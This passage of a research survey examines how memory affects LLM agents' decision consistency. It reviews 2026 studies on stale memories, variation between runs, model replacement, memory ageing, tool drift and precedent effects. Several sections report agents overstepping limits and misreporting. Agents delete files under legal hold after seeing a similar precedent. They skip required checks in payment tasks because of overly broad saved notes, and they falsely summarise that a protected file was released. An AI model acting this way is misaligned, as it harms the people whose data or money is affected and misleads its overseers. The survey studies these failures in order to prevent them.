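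A simpler remedy worked better on a sample of 60 scenarios. Before answering, the model had to write out how each relevant value had changed and what it was now. This raised the share of correct answers by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and search systems. Compared with an equally long prompt that asked only for relevant information, the gain was 15 to 32 points. The method works only if the full conversation fits in the prompt.

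### Momento: acting for a returning customer

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents that make reservations and place orders for a simulated customer who returns over several sessions. It has 161 tasks. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state, give a suitable reply and make the required tool calls in the right order.

Gemma 4 31B, the best of five models, passed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48% in all three. The most common failure was a missing tool call, usually a lookup. For example, agents often didn't check which benefits a customer's membership included. Merin and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed the customer's earlier situation still applied.

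This matches Nakayashiki's finding that agents often act on an inherited constraint without opening its source. Because the test requires tool calls, an agent can fail even if its order is right, but lucky guesses don't count as successes.

### What the tests don't score

| Test | What counts as success | Do earlier facts or choices stop applying? |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena | The right products, itinerary or final answer | No |
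| STALE | An answer that takes the change into account | Always |
| StateMemBench | The current value | In some cases |
| Momento | The right database state, reply and tool calls | In some cases |

None of them checks whether an agent departed from an earlier decision for a recorded reason. STALE comes closest, but an agent passes its recognition question if the answer shows awareness that the old information may no longer be valid. The agent doesn't have to identify what changed or save a reason for the next session.

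None of them lets an attacker write to the memory store either. Chao and colleagues use "adversarial" to describe questions with a false premise, not planted memories. In STALE, the later remark is always true and comes from the user. A system tuned to that pattern might accept the web page's claim about Vendor B as another update.

The scores also predate the strongest models now available. The newest model tested in MemoryArena was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the newest in STALE were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two studies mostly used smaller models. The TRACE study described earlier reports later STALE scores, but its own result comes from a Qwen model.

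A test of decision consistency could run session 4 in four versions: with only R2, with only the web page note, with both, and with neither. The agent should reopen the exclusion whenever R2 is present and keep it in force otherwise. In the version with both, the test would have to score the saved reason as well as the order.

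## Repeated runs and replaced models: different decisions from the same memory

Suppose the purchasing agent's memory store is complete and up to date in session 5. It holds R2, the policy limit on late orders, the decision to lift Vendor B's exclusion, and a rule for choosing between eligible vendors. The agent may still order from Vendor B in one run and from Vendor C in the next, because a language model samples its output. A new model can use the same entries differently, and an unrelated memory can change the terms of an order.

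### Repeating the same case

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded agent runs on two synthetic office tasks. In one task, the agent investigates an alert about a financial transaction, using tools that check for sanctions, look up the customer and calculate a risk score. It then escalates the alert, dismisses it or marks it for investigation. The table shows the share of cases on which all runs agreed.

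| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% |

The scores are hard to compare because more runs give an agent more chances to disagree with itself. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%, but eight runs all agree with probability 43%. Sonnet's 82% and GPT-OSS's 86% therefore understate how much the two differ in consistency. Depending on how the runs split, two runs of the same case would disagree 12% to 18% of the time for Sonnet and 3.5% to 10.5% of the time for GPT-OSS.

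The settings differed too. The local models, including Qwen, ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, while the Claude models ran at their provider's default. The software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't read a decision in the agent's answer, so some of the agreement may come from the software.

Sonnet's 44% looks worse than it is, because the model used the same set of tools in every run of each case and varied only their order or repetition. In the second task, which involved faulty data records, the set of tools differed between runs in 44% of cases. One record contained a negative trade price. All three runs chose to quarantine it, but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), adds that agreement between runs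 can hide missing records, unauthorised actions and unfinished work.

Including a model's earlier decision in the prompt doesn't reliably keep its next decision consistent. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that, in Korean-language scenarios about student decisions, models reversed their own earlier answer at rates from 1% to 85%. Requiring newer models to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding cut their average reversal rate from 38.5% to 6.9%. This result favours decision records with separate fields for facts and inferences, although the study didn't measure whether the more consistent decisions were better.

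### How small differences add up

If an agent departs from its usual decision with probability $d$ in each session, and the sessions are independent, the probability of at least one departure in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

With $d = 0.05$, this is 23% after 5 sessions, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20.

The independence assumption matters a lot because an agent may be stable on clear cases and erratic on close ones. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents carried out a forbidden request. After one kind of history, Qwen3.5-4B did so in 30% of single runs. If every request carried an independent 30% risk, the chance of at least one violation in ten attempts would be 97%. When the researchers used new test items and repeated each request ten times in fresh sessions, the measured rate of at least one violation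 was 45%. An average over many cases therefore can't show how often the agent will change its decision about Vendor B, and the company would have to repeat that case to find out.

Memory also makes sessions depend on one another. If session 5 happens to choose Vendor C and saves the choice, session 6 may retrieve it and choose Vendor C again. The purchasing records would then look stable, even though the first choice was partly due to chance.

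### The same memory in a new model

A company that replaces an agent's model usually keeps the memory files and expects the agent to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested that expectation in 5,760 runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model received the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a workplace scenario, after which the user challenged its choice.

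The researchers also loaded the files into the same model a second time, to separate the effect of the new model from ordinary variation. Reloading changed the share of compliant decisions by at most 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance.

| Models compared | Difference in compliance, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
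| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

The differences are small, and the second interval barely excludes zero, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Kang and colleagues conclude that changing the model can preserve an agent's behaviour for some pairs, such as GLM and DeepSeek. But similar averages don't show that two models make the same decisions. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. If they did so in different scenarios, they could disagree in almost 12% of runs.

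Asking the agents about their intentions revealed none of this. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, yet between 2.9% and 6.2% of final choices broke them, depending on the model. The question was general, so one about a specific rule might have been more informative.

How much the memory helped also depended on the model. Removing the description and memories lowered Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to GLM or DeepSeek. After a model upgrade, a purchasing agent could similarly retrieve the full decision record on Vendor B but give it less weight than the previous model did.

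The format of the notes can also matter. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four formats. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, records with fixed fields transferred reliably, while accuracy with condensed prose notes rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. Goyal and Ray advise developers to treat an upgrade as a memory migration and test the new model on the old store first. For the purchasing agent, that would mean rerunning past decisions, including cases where a correction should change the outcome.

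### Fifty sessions of use

Decisions can also change over a long deployment even when the model and the relevant facts stay the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this decline "ageing". They tested ten memory systems on generated conversations, mostly 50 sessions long, and compared answers at sessions 8 and 50.

One system kept the raw conversations, so it lost nothing, and searched them by similarity. Its accuracy on facts that had never changed still fell by 37 percentage points, because similar entries about other people and projects displaced the right one in the search results. The drop was the same with GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-6 Luna, since a better model can't use an entry that the search doesn't return. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt asked for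 a bare value, which discourages an agent from saying it doesn't know.

Consolidating, a system that rewrites its notes, tracked the latest values well but lost many facts that had never changed. Such a system could lose a long-standing exclusion because nobody had mentioned it for months.

Replacing the model can speed up the loss of stored facts, because the model also writes the notes. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 points lower than in a matching run without the change. The newer model was worse at preserving facts when it rewrote the notes. The change made almost no difference to systems that search stored conversations or separate entries. A company can therefore swap models with little risk to the contents of those stores, but should keep a protected copy of any store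 that the model rewrites.

Zhu and colleagues also turned their questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", which requires the agent to remember which gym that is. Every system they tested this way was less accurate on the tasks than on the questions. When the agents failed, they usually wrote a draft that looked complete, and only in a minority of cases did they ask the user for the missing detail. The urgent order is also a task that depends on a remembered detail.

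### Preferences that change tool settings

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an irrelevant memory can change how an agent carries out a decision. In one scenario, the agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When it later merges a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

The benchmark has 105 such scenarios. In each, the agent makes the same tool call without memories, with neutral memories about the user's life, and with memories that show a trait such as impatience or thrift. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings with a worse value than in the run without memories. Across eight models, this rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones.

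These are worst-case figures, because a language model rewrote the scenarios over several rounds to maximize the effect, often using words that also appeared among the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues replaced the memories with ones written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The effect also persisted with Mem0 and two other memory systems, which often stored a remark about private life as a general instruction.

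Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every harmful memory in the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. On harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

A purchasing agent that remembers its manager usually books the cheapest flights could choose the right vendor but leave out delivery insurance. The origin labels described earlier wouldn't catch this, because the memory is genuine and comes from the user. A company could instead set options like insurance in its purchasing policy, so that the model doesn't choose them.

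### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

Sticking more closely to what they did before might make agents vary less, but Tian and colleagues found a serious drawback. They gave agents queues of ten items to process, such as files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for example because of an active legal hold. In one version of the queue, the third item was a similar file whose hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. In the other version, it was an ordinary file.

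With all 13 open-weight models, agents broke the rule more often after the similar file. With Nemotron-3.5, the share of runs that broke it rose from 5.5% (84 of 1,536) to 52.9% (813 of 1,536). With Seed-OSS-36B, the increase was only 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance in that test.

Tian and colleagues then edited the agent's history to find out what it was copying. When they replaced the earlier deletion with a skip, the agent became more likely to skip the protected file. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Training the agents on the decisions of a less affected model also nearly eliminated the violations.

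The experiment ran within single sessions, and the models' extended reasoning was off in the main tests. But some agents wrote in their closing summary that the protected file had also been released. If an agent saved such a summary, a later session would inherit a false precedent.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found a similar problem between sessions. During a minor coding task, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent saved a note of this. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, such as payments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs with such notes, compared with less than 1% without them.

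The notes were often too broad. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as wider than the user's instruction. But Liang and colleagues distinguish this from a second error. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations that the original conversation covers, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ those that the note covers, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent acts on the note. An action in situation $x$ goes too far if

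$$x \in \mathrm{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)$$

If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. Otherwise, it applied the note outside its scope. Even with raw transcripts, which preserve the original scope, the two models acted without the check in 10% to 60% of runs. A scope field in the decision record would therefore help only if the agent followed it or other software enforced it.

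Telling agents to be consistent can make them less safe. *History Anchors* (2026) found that one sentence telling agents to stay consistent, combined with a history of unsafe actions, raised unsafe choices from 0% to at least 90% in every safety-trained flagship model tested.

### Copying an outcome or applying its reasons

Decision consistency, as defined at the start, requires a reason that still holds, and resemblance to an earlier case is not such a reason. Suppose the company lifts Vendor B's exclusion because of R2. Vendor D is also excluded for late deliveries, but nobody has corrected its figure of 4 late orders in 10. An agent that copies Vendor B's outcome lifts Vendor D's exclusion too, while an agent that applies the reason keeps it.

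To separate the two, a test has to change past outcomes and past facts independently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with refund and claim requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In one case, a customer had played a game for three hours, past the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, but an update had removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six runs when three similar past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across 65 borderline requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points.

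The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the model saw past cases without their recorded decisions, it approved new requests 26.2 percentage points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside stronger cases. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers would approve as on those they would deny, so it doesn't seem to correct the model's mistakes, though the estimates are imprecise.

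Following a recorded outcome isn't always an error, however. These requests were close calls, and if a policy leaves room for judgement, treating similar customers alike is a good reason to follow precedent. A test for harmful imitation should therefore use cases that the written policy settles:

| Change to the store | Agent that copies outcomes | Agent that applies reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the recorded decision on Vendor B but leave its facts alone | Treats Vendor D differently | Treats Vendor D as before |
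| Correct Vendor D's late-delivery figure to 1 in 10 but leave past decisions alone | Keeps treating Vendor D as before | Reopens Vendor D's exclusion |

As in the earlier reruns of session 4, the company needs to run each version many times with every model it uses. It needs both tests because an agent that always excludes Vendor D would pass the first and fail the second.
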